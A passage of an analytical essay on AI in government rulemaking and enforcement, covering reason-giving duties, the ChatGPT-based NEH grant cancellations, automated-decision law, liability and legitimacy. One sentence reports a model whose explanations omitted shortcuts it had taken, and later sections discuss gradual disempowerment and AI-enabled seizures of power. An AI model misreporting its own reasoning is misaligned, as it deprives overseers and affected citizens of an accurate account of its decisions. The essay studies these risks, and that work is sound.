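Which view applies probably depends on what the LLM contributed. If the agency used it to estimate what a late payment costs a bank, the estimate is evidence, and the bank is entitled to know where it came from. If the LLM only wrote up the staff's analysis, a court can judge the analysis without knowing who wrote the sentences. Comment summaries are harder to classify. Summarizing seems clerical, but the person who decides may never see a point that the summary omits.

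### The actual grounds

A court judges a rule on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If the agency justified the $10 cap in the preamble by citing banks' costs, its lawyers can't later defend the cap as a way to reduce household debt. The Supreme Court set out this principle in its *Chenery* decisions of the 1940s. The principle doesn't exclude reasons just because an LLM wrote them. They are the agency's reasons if officials adopted them before issuing the rule.

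The stated reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to ask about citizenship on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court found that the commerce secretary had decided to add the question before anyone supplied that reason, and called the explanation "contrived". The late-fee rule would be similarly vulnerable if an LLM wrote reasons to justify a cap the agency head had already promised in private. People can write contrived reasons too, but a staff economist might object or tell someone later.

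In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling argues that officials who have a legal duty to give reasons may not outsource the writing of them, because people discover the flaws in a policy while trying to explain it. She thinks that editing someone else's draft isn't enough, since a busy editor tends to accept its framing. In her view, the duty belongs to the agency as a whole, so staff can write the preambles instead of the cabinet secretary.

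A duty on officials to write the reasons for a rule themselves would forbid much of what agencies already do. *Rulemaking by Contract*, a study based on a survey and 45 interviews, found that contractors take part in almost every stage of rulemaking. Dooling and Potter, in *Regulatory Body Shops*, warn that relying on contractors can put rules in legal jeopardy, but accept that some agencies lack the staff to manage without them. A duty to examine and understand the reasons would be easier to defend. An official who tests an LLM's draft against the evidence may think harder than one who copies paragraphs from the last rule. However, outsiders can hardly tell whether an official has examined and understood the reasons.

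### What challengers can't see

According to the abstract of Dooling's 2026 paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), anyone challenging an agency's improper use of AI has to know which rules the agency drafted with it. Agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rules, and AI-written text can pass for human writing. For example, the Transportation Department reportedly drafted an aviation rule with AI, but outsiders can't easily challenge the rule because they don't know which one it is.

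The presumption of regularity makes this worse, because courts ordinarily assume that an agency is telling the truth about the process it followed, the records it relied on and its reasons (Kranz 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). A challenger usually needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper conduct to look behind the official record. So the bank may need evidence about the LLM before a court will order the agency to hand over its own.

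Dooling argues that the presumption was acceptable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their rules. Contractors weakened that assumption, and in her view AI "undermines it completely". That seems too strong when staff only use an LLM to tidy their prose. But the presumption saves courts from questioning officials about every decision, and it makes less sense when the officials may not know why the document says what it does.

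If the preamble cites a study that doesn't exist or contradicts the data, the bank can still challenge that without knowing who wrote it. The lack of information is most harmful when the fault can't be seen in the published rule, as when an LLM leaves an objection out of its summary or nobody has read the draft. The bank that made the objection could notice that the agency hadn't answered it, but couldn't tell whether officials had considered it and thought it insignificant.

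### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A court ruling of 7 May 2026 shows how hard it can be to find out who made a decision and why. In April 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting team, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million, and the grant-holders sued. The case concerns grants, not regulations, but the government's defence raised the same questions.

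In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how a DOGE employee pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no with an explanation of fewer than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

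When the court asked for the record behind the decision, the government produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Judge McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to produce more. It then produced about 3,700 further documents, which revealed the use of AI.

McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. She would presumably have ruled the same way if people had sorted the grants by the same criteria. The government tried to blame the classifications on ChatGPT. SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected* quotes her reply: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT."

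This makes it harder for an agency to escape responsibility by blaming its software. But McMahon didn't decide the APA claims, so the ruling doesn't settle whether LLM-written reasons can satisfy the duty to explain a rule. The case also supports Dooling's worry. McMahon could see that the first record was inadequate because it contained no explanation of how anyone had chosen the grants. A regulation with 200 fluent pages of LLM-written reasons wouldn't have such an obvious gap.

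Other lawsuits, such as Democracy Forward's for records of AI use in deregulation, are still at that earlier stage. Even a successful challenge to a rule might soon achieve less. The administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may strike down a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides they may not, a bank that proved an LLM had botched the late-fee rule might win relief only for itself.

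### Europe and Britain

European law concentrates on decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for laws that authorise automation and include safeguards. The last exception matters most to regulators, because it lets a legislature authorise automated penalties. Article 22 protects only human beings, so a sole trader can rely on it but a company can't.

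In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to evade the EU's restrictions on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if customs officers confirm nearly every charge that software proposes, the proposal may count as the decision, even though an officer signs each one. The judgment concerned a private loan, so courts would still have to extend it to officials.

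Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Under this rule, software could apply the EU's flat €3 duty to five identical T-shirts, but it probably could not set the size of a fine when the law lets an official weigh the circumstances.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this kind of use to December 2027 at the latest. Even once they apply, many economic regulators would be exempt. The Act treats some police uses as high-risk, but according to its preamble, this category shouldn't include systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs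 authorities. Systems that decide whether to grant or reclaim essential public benefits are on the high-risk list. So although either mistake could do a family serious financial harm, the Act could cover software that wrongly reclaims their benefits but not software that wrongly fines them over their tax return.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed significant automated decisions if people are told about them and can comment, contest the result and have a person intervene. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". An officer who confirms two thousand charges a day probably isn't meaningfully involved, so the authority could keep automating but would owe each person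 these safeguards.

### Is a computer's output a decision?

Most of these laws assume that an authority has made a decision that someone can challenge. An Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), casts doubt on that assumption. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a system that generated letters from a template, and the system sent Mr Pintarich a letter the officer hadn't checked. It said the tax office would accept about A$839,000 as a lump sum, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then said the letter was a mistake and he still owed more interest.

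Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process that reaches a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had decided to waive the interest. The third judge, Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that people should be able to rely on what looks like an official decision.

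The majority's test gives odd results when a process is fully automated. If software issues a fine and nobody has thought about it, there may be no decision, and so perhaps no valid fine. That would help the person fined, except that a court that can review only "decisions" might then have nothing to review. The test would also let an authority disown computer errors in people's favour, while people kept paying when an error went against them because few would know they could object.

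Legislatures can authorise automated decisions by statute. Australian social security law lets officials arrange for computers to make decisions and treats those decisions as the officials' own. Britain passed a similar provision for tax in 2020, after taxpayers argued that notices from the tax authority's computers were invalid because no officer had issued them. Such laws settle who made a decision, but they don't make an unlawful decision lawful. The debts that Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated from averaged income would have been just as invalid if an official had calculated them by hand.

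### One wrongful penalty

Being able to appeal a decision doesn't guarantee compensation. Suppose a sole trader imports fitness bands into the United States, where customs uses a system that a contractor built on another company's LLM. The system misreads the currency on her invoice and concludes that she under-declared the goods' value. It drafts a $5,000 penalty, which an officer approves within seconds. Customs holds the goods until she pays, and she loses a $40,000 order. On appeal she proves the mistake and gets the $5,000 back. She then tries to recover the $40,000.

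She could first try suing the officer, who approved the penalty without looking at the invoice. But when a federal employee is careless at work, US law generally makes the government the defendant instead. The Supreme Court has also become very reluctant to let people sue federal officials for damages over constitutional violations.

The agency is the natural defendant, since it chose the system and set the officer's workload. The APA lets a court cancel the penalty but doesn't provide damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the government, but it excludes officials' policy choices, which might include the decision to automate. It also excludes most claims over customs duties and goods held by customs, so her claim would probably fail however careless the agency had been.

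The contractor may have written the faulty code that reads currencies, but she has no contract with it, and negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by a stranger. The contractor may also have a defence if it built what the agency specified. The agency might recover money under its own contract with the contractor, but that money wouldn't go to her.

A claim against the LLM's developer would be even harder to win. She would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused her loss, when the error might have come from the contractor's code, the agency's instructions or a bad scan. If nobody recorded which version of the model handled her invoice, she may be unable to prove either point.

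Four parties contributed to a $40,000 loss, and she might recover none of it. She might have a stronger claim against the authority in the EU, where the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of it. But she would have to prove a breach, and a wrong penalty isn't automatically one. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a lost order doesn't qualify.

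Agencies often say that a person will make the final decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, plans to draft enforcement actions with AI but regards the final determination as a government function, according to the National Law Review. This makes clear whose decision it is, but an officer also approved the trader's penalty, and that approval didn't help her recover her loss.

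### Disclosure, records and liability

The simplest remedy for Dooling's problem is to make agencies disclose how they used AI in each rule. Congress already requires them to publish inventories of their AI tools, but an inventory doesn't show which rules a tool helped to write. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests asking agencies for this information during the comment period. His organisation did this for a proposed rule on federal employment, asking which product the agency had used, what prompts it had entered, what output it received, and how staff had checked and used the results. Ascher accepts that existing law may not require disclosure of every use, but argues that agencies probably have to give a reasoned answer to such a request.

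Voluntary disclosure of AI use is unlikely to work. Jones and Ünel note that learning about AI use might tip an already suspicious judge against a rule, so an agency with something to hide has good reason to stay silent. A legal duty to disclose would need a threshold, or agencies would file so many notices about spelling corrections that the important cases would be hard to find. The duty could apply when an LLM has summarised comments, supplied evidence or written the reasons for a rule.

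A named official could also take responsibility for each system, but this would achieve little if the official had no power over its output. DOGE staff put the typed signature of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, on the agency's grant cancellation letters. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons, and when he asked DOGE to spare some grants, it refused. A useful rule would require that the named official know how the output was made and have the power to reject it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* recommends that reviewers see the prompts along with the text, so that they can notice when a colleague has led the model to its conclusion.

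Courts also need the prompts and outputs. The DOGE employee's spreadsheet had preserved ChatGPT's answer on each grant, and without it the plaintiffs would have had trouble proving what happened. An agency should keep the prompts, outputs and model version for at least as long as someone can sue. It may not be able to recreate the outputs later, because suppliers retire old models and an LLM may answer the same question differently the next time.

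None of this would compensate the trader. Lawfare raises the question of whether Congress should let people sue for damages when the federal government violates their rights using AI. A broader law could make the agency pay for proven losses from any wrongful automated penalty, even if no one was careless, and then let it recover the money from its contractor. The trader would only need to prove that the penalty was wrong and what it cost her. The agency, which can read the logs and the contract, would have to work out who made the mistake.

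Agencies that have to compensate people for software errors might stop enforcing difficult rules to avoid paying. Legislators could cap the payments or set fixed sums for small cases, as Robodebt's second settlement did. A harder objection is that someone harmed by an officer's identical mistake would get nothing. That seems unfair, but one software error can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, so the public has more reason to insist that the agency pay for it.

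### Approval by the legislature

All these remedies leave the executive free to adopt a system first and defend it later. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring Congress's permission beforehand. Congress would list high-risk uses and ban AI from them by default. To use a system for one of them, the president would submit its design, test results, safeguards and permitted users, and Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to allow it. The bill could set an expiry date and say which later changes would need another vote. Narrow systems and testing would be exempt. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face civil and criminal penalties.

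The argument starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Senators don't approve every clerk, because one bad clerk can do only limited harm. But if a single AI system did the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of who leads the department. Congress also can't write rules in advance for every choice developers make, but it can judge a finished proposal.

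The proposal is aimed mainly at policing, intelligence and the military, and would not cover many other agencies. A system that screened tax returns for criminal prosecution might need a vote in Congress, while one that drafted late-fee rules or charged customs duty probably wouldn't. The proposal could be extended to economic regulation, but some of the systems used there do routine work, and Congress would have little time to examine each one.

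LawAI accepts that the most compelling objection to its proposal is that it relies on a gridlocked and unpopular Congress. Members may lack the expertise to judge an AI system, and a party could block a useful one to embarrass the president. In response, LawAI proposes a new office of technical experts, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. The office would help members judge AI systems, but it wouldn't give them a reason to compromise.

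If a supplier releases a better model every few months and Congress takes a year to approve each one, agencies will use outdated systems or ask for permission so broad that the vote means little. Congress could instead approve a type of task and set conditions, such as a maximum error rate and a right to compensation. It could require a new vote only when an agency wanted to give the system more authority, for example by letting it impose penalties it had previously only recommended.

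## Would regulation by AI be legitimate?

A court can find a late-fee cap lawful without asking whether an agency run largely by software should have the power to set one. That question is about the agency's legitimacy, a word with two meanings that people often confuse.

### Acceptance and the right to rule

An authority is legitimate in one sense if the people under it believe it rules rightfully, which researchers can measure with surveys. It is legitimate in a second sense if it has the right to rule, whatever people believe. Many people who paid Australia's Robodebt demands presumably believed, wrongly, that the government was entitled to the money.

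Stone and Mittelstadt argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that writers on automated decisions often confuse the right to decide with public acceptance, accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. An accountant who broke into a tax office and corrected every return would have no authority to change them, even if every correction were right.

Philosophers disagree about whether the right to rule depends on results, procedure or both. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, thinks both matter. If only results counted, officials could treat a witness cruelly whenever that made their decision more accurate, while a purely procedural standard could justify a plainly harmful decision as long as the process was respectful. Most objections to AI regulators concern procedure, and many of the replies appeal to results, so on Danaher's view neither side can settle the question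 by ignoring the other.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is about acceptance. Social media gave people cheaper and wider ways to speak, yet they still asked why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Abiri expects AI systems to meet the same resistance even if they work well, and proposes three remedies. For the EU's customs duty, they might mean that:

- a body people already recognise, such as a parliament, adopts the rules the software follows;
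- the authority publishes those rules in plain language, with a record of each change;
- importers can get a quick, impartial second look at a charge.

Public acceptance alone is a poor test of whether an authority has the right to rule. Abiri cites an experiment in China in which the outward forms of law made people see policies as more legitimate, even controversial ones such as online censorship. An authority could gain the same advantage by publishing impressive-looking rules that its software doesn't follow, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

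### When do people accept AI decisions?

Several experiments have tested how much human involvement matters. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, had 572 people judge EU decisions made by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated joint decisions as highly as those by politicians alone on process and results, but thought joint decisions gave citizens less of a say.

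For *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked people in Britain to compare systems for handling visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally raised acceptance, though for parking permits people preferred limited human input to wide discretion. Acceptance also rose when the system was accurate, offered appeals and involved no private company.

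Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that involving a person made algorithmic public decisions seem more legitimate even when serious errors were likely. Green's survey of oversight policies showed that human reviewers often fail to catch errors. An authority could therefore win public acceptance by adding a reviewer who changes almost no decisions.

People also judge a system by how it treats them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) asked online workers about an algorithm that decided who received a qualification. Workers thought it fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their views more than learning that it was badly biased against some groups. The study didn't involve a government decision, but the finding suggests that a survey of taxpayers who have never been accused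 by software will overstate how many would accept such an accusation.

All four studies are older than the AI systems that agencies would use now, and attitudes may have changed as people became more familiar with AI. The finding about favourable outcomes seems least likely to be out of date, since it has little to do with the technology.

### Rule-makers whom voters can remove

The democratic objection has three premises:

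1. A government may bind people only by rules whose makers answer to them.
2. Rule-makers answer to people because voters can remove them.
3. Voters can't remove an AI system.

It follows that an AI system may not make binding rules.

But voters can't remove a tariff expert or a bank examiner either, only the politicians who oversee them. Critics of human agencies have long complained about this. *As Far as Reasonably Practicable*, published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, argues that when Congress hands over its power, "the regulator neither needs consent nor must give an account". Anyone who accepts human agencies already accepts an indirect link between voters and rules, so the second premise is too strict. The dispute is about whether that link survives when software does the regulating.

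In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that regulation by AI would be legitimate because officials give the software its goal and can reject the rule it picks or "pull the plug" on it. They add that the software lacks the self-interest that makes courts wary of letting private companies write rules.

This reply is less convincing for LLMs, because Coglianese and Lehr had in mind software that chooses among options people have specified. They wrote that algorithms couldn't craft the content of a rule from scratch, but an LLM can do that from a vague instruction, so the official may contribute much less. Coglianese and Lehr also concede that in fast-moving settings officials may only be able to reverse a rule afterwards. The link to voters is fairly strong for a late-fee cap that an official studies for a month, and weak for trading rules that software changes every few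 minutes.

Software can even make some political choices easier for voters to see. Coglianese and Lehr point out that an agency often has to tell its software how bad a false positive is compared with a missed violation. Suppose a tax authority considers one wrongful accusation as bad as five evaders who escape. If p is the chance that a taxpayer is an evader, the software should accuse only when

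p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5, or p > 5/6 ≈ 83%.

A human auditor also strikes this balance, but may never put a number on it. A legislature could debate the five and vote to make it ten, which would raise the threshold to 91 per cent. Coglianese and Lehr warn that a junior analyst might pick the number without realising how far its effects reach. They also expected the most important regulatory choices to be hard to quantify in this way, because people can't agree on numbers such as the weights in a welfare formula.

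### Reasons that people can contest

Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information and so shape what people can do. Nobody has to hand power to a robot for this to happen. He argues as follows:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

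He compares this with rule by an educated elite. The philosopher David Estlund argued that even if some people did know best, that wouldn't entitle them to rule, because they would still have to justify their rule in terms others could understand and accept.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand why, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that a series of improvements that each seem sensible could make public decision-making similarly dependent on software.

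Danaher argues that a state that uses force against its citizens owes them a chance to examine the factors it relies on. So if software picks out likely tax evaders, it isn't enough for taxpayers to know its purpose. They should also be able to find out how it picks them. But he doesn't want to scrap such software, because revenue agencies are short of staff, evasion takes money from public services, and algorithms can find patterns that officials miss.

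Failing to enforce a rule is also a legitimacy problem. Timcke (2025), who is critical of AI agents in government, lists equality before the law among the conditions for using power legitimately. When customs officers check hardly any low-value items, an honest seller pays for safety tests and loses business to one who doesn't. The rule then burdens mainly those who choose to obey it. If software is the only way to enforce the rule on everyone, refusing to use it also treats people unequally. This is a good but incomplete argument for automation, because a government might instead hire more officers or write a rule that is easier to enforce.

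In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues against Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. That may be true of the software, but a customs authority that buys an opaque system still owes the importer a reason for its decision.

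It is better to ask what kind of explanation people need. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines two popular kinds and finds that both shift power in unwelcome ways. One tells people what they would have to change to get a different result. An importer might learn that customs would have released her goods if she had used another carrier. She can act on that, but she can't tell whether the criterion makes sense, so the authority gains influence over how she runs her business. The other discloses technical details, which mostly empowers the experts at AI companies who can understand them.

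Pamuk instead proposes "system-level justifications", in which the authority explains in ordinary language how its system distributes benefits and burdens across the population, and defends that distribution by standards set through politics. The racial disparity in US tax audits shows why this approach could work. Much of the disparity came from a decision to avoid audits that find nothing, which taxpayers could have understood and disputed without seeing any code.

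This meets much of Danaher's objection to how a system treats the public as a whole. It does less for someone accused of tax evasion, who needs to know why the system picked her. LLMs can now draft such an explanation for every taxpayer, which they couldn't do when Danaher was writing in 2016, but the explanation may leave out the real reasons for the model's decision. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run in which the model's explanations left out shortcuts it had taken.

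He also doubted that people could rely on their own AI assistants to make sense of official systems, because somebody else would have built the assistants. Somebody else does still build them, but this is less worrying when people can compare answers from several competing assistants, none of them run by the tax office.

### Power given for expertise

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to determine how much home care disabled people needed. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and that they and their partners had often lacked the expertise to detect its errors.

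Calo and Citron think such cases threaten the justification for having agencies at all:

1. Legislatures may give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can adapt to new conditions.
2. An agency that relies on software it doesn't understand uses neither its expertise nor its flexibility.
3. So the agency loses its claim to that power.

If the agency adds nothing, Congress could buy the software itself. "A Congress of machines has no need for a middle person", they write. They distinguish buying software from hiring contractors, who can at least exercise judgement and explain their actions.

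The first premise is the standard view among American lawyers, though it is only one account of why agencies have power. Calo and Citron themselves qualify the second. They note that their examples come from lawsuits and may be the worst cases, or only the ones that came to light. They also accept that officials could become experts in the systems they use, but are sceptical after two decades of evidence. They recommend that agencies choose tools that add to their own expertise, and don't want to ban the technology.

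Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms with the thermometers that food regulators use. An official can rely on a thermometer without knowing how to build one, as long as she notices when it is broken. Arkansas failed to notice that its software was broken. On this view, an agency can remain legitimate if its staff know how to test the software and when to overrule it, even if they couldn't do its calculations by hand.

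Critics of automation also tend to assume that officials are capable. Coglianese and Lai note in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, some of which have led to major tragedies. Human staff are also supposed to offer empathy, which Coglianese and Lehr say makes institutions seem more legitimate, but Coglianese later cautioned against overstating the empathy of existing bureaucracies.

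Calo and Citron complained that the software of their time lacked "the benefits of expertise almost entirely". That is no longer true of the best AI systems, which contain a great deal of knowledge about tariffs and tax. If expertise justifies power, the case for giving power to a system that outperforms an agency's staff might seem stronger than the case for giving it to the staff. Caputo makes the milder point that relying on those who know more isn't always a bad idea.

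Taken too far, though, this argument becomes the inference Estlund warned against, that whoever knows best has the right to rule. Being best at classifying watches doesn't entitle anyone to decide how heavily to tax them. Expertise can justify delegating questions that have right answers, but people still have to decide what the rule is for.

### Who controls the model?

Automation gives more power to whoever controls the software, because the government needs fewer officials to carry out an order and so fewer people can stop a bad one. A minister who wants to punish hostile business owners with tax audits would normally need the help of many officials, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. If software selects the audits, a few people could add a criterion that applies to every taxpayer the same day.

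The supplier of an AI system, rather than the government, may be the one who controls it. Suppose a financial regulator and the forty banks it supervises all rent one company's model. The company could change how the model reads risk reports, or threaten to withdraw it when the regulator proposes a rule the company dislikes. It can also be unclear whether the government or the supplier is responsible, as in Arkansas, where officials and vendors blamed each other.

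Abiri notes that AI companies already write rules for how their models should behave, and some call these rules constitutions. A company can draft them carefully and even set up an appeals board, but this doesn't give it public authority, because no political community chose it to make the rules.

Coglianese suggests in reply that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than people are. Officials sometimes ignore the law or favour the firms they hope to work for, and software has no such career interests. But software that faithfully follows instructions strengthens whoever controls them, which could be the legislature or a minister who can change them in private.

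Abiri's remedy is "public constitutional AI", in which a legislature or agency would adopt a model's governing rules in public, give reasons for them, and revise them through an open procedure. Auditors could then compare the model's instructions with the published version. An agency could also keep its own copy of a model so that the supplier couldn't alter or withdraw it, though it might have to use a less capable one.

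These measures would help most against a supplier, or a minister acting in secret, but would do little against a government that openly uses its majority to adopt oppressive instructions. Courts and voters have to deal with that, as they do when the inspectors are human.

### States that become too strong or too weak

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of decisions. They build on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe freedom as a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

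AGI could make a state too powerful or too weak. A tax authority that can examine every payment can also see who funds an opposition newspaper. But if companies and private groups adopt AGI while agencies do not, the state may be unable to enforce its rules, and people may stop taking it seriously. Refusing to automate is therefore also risky. Coglianese and Lehr similarly argue that regulators must keep pace with firms that use automated tools. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, they write that automation might be "even essential" for overseeing high-speed trading.

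Near-complete enforcement would also change the effect of existing laws. Legislators may set a fine high because they expect officials to catch few offenders. At the EU's inspection rate for low-value items, deterring evasion of a €3 duty could take a fine of more than €46,000. If software caught every evader, a fine of a few euros would be enough, and keeping the larger one would be cruel. A government that automates enforcement should reconsider its penalties at the same time.

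Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and new ways for citizens to take part. These recommendations are sensible but too general to determine how much a particular agency should automate.

Agencies may be bad at using AI, which is one reason to doubt that it will quickly produce an overmighty state. The paper itself cites a field study of a tax department whose software flagged firms as fraudulent. Inspections confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results, and its follow-up was slow and inconsistent. This is only modestly reassuring, since more capable AI agents might do the follow-up themselves.

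### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on human work and cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI replaces them, the state has less reason to serve their interests. Changes in one institution also speed up changes in others, for example when automated companies use their wealth to influence the law.

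Suppose taxes on wages supply most of a government's revenue. The government loses money if workers are too poor or too angry to work, so it has to consider their interests. If taxes on a few automated companies supplied 80 per cent of revenue instead, unhappy citizens would hardly affect the budget, and the government would have a strong reason to please the companies. Elections might continue, but voters would have lost one of their main sources of leverage.

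AI regulators would add slightly to this, because an inspectorate that runs on software doesn't have to keep the goodwill of its staff or hear their complaints, as one with 5,000 employees does.

People who lose economic leverage may keep their political power. Democracies support pensioners who no longer work, because pensioners vote and because other people think they deserve it. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and stayed one, while many oil states that weren't democracies have remained autocratic, so much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

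In a comment on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intended. People could then ask their own AI systems whether they were losing influence, and have those systems protect their interests. He worried more about a small group of people using AI to take power.

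That answer works best for people who still have property, votes and a capable AI system of their own. It also assumes they can act together once they see the problem. In Critch's production-web story, countries loosen their rules because stricter countries lose business. Good advice from an AI system wouldn't remove that pressure, though it might help governments negotiate a common rule.
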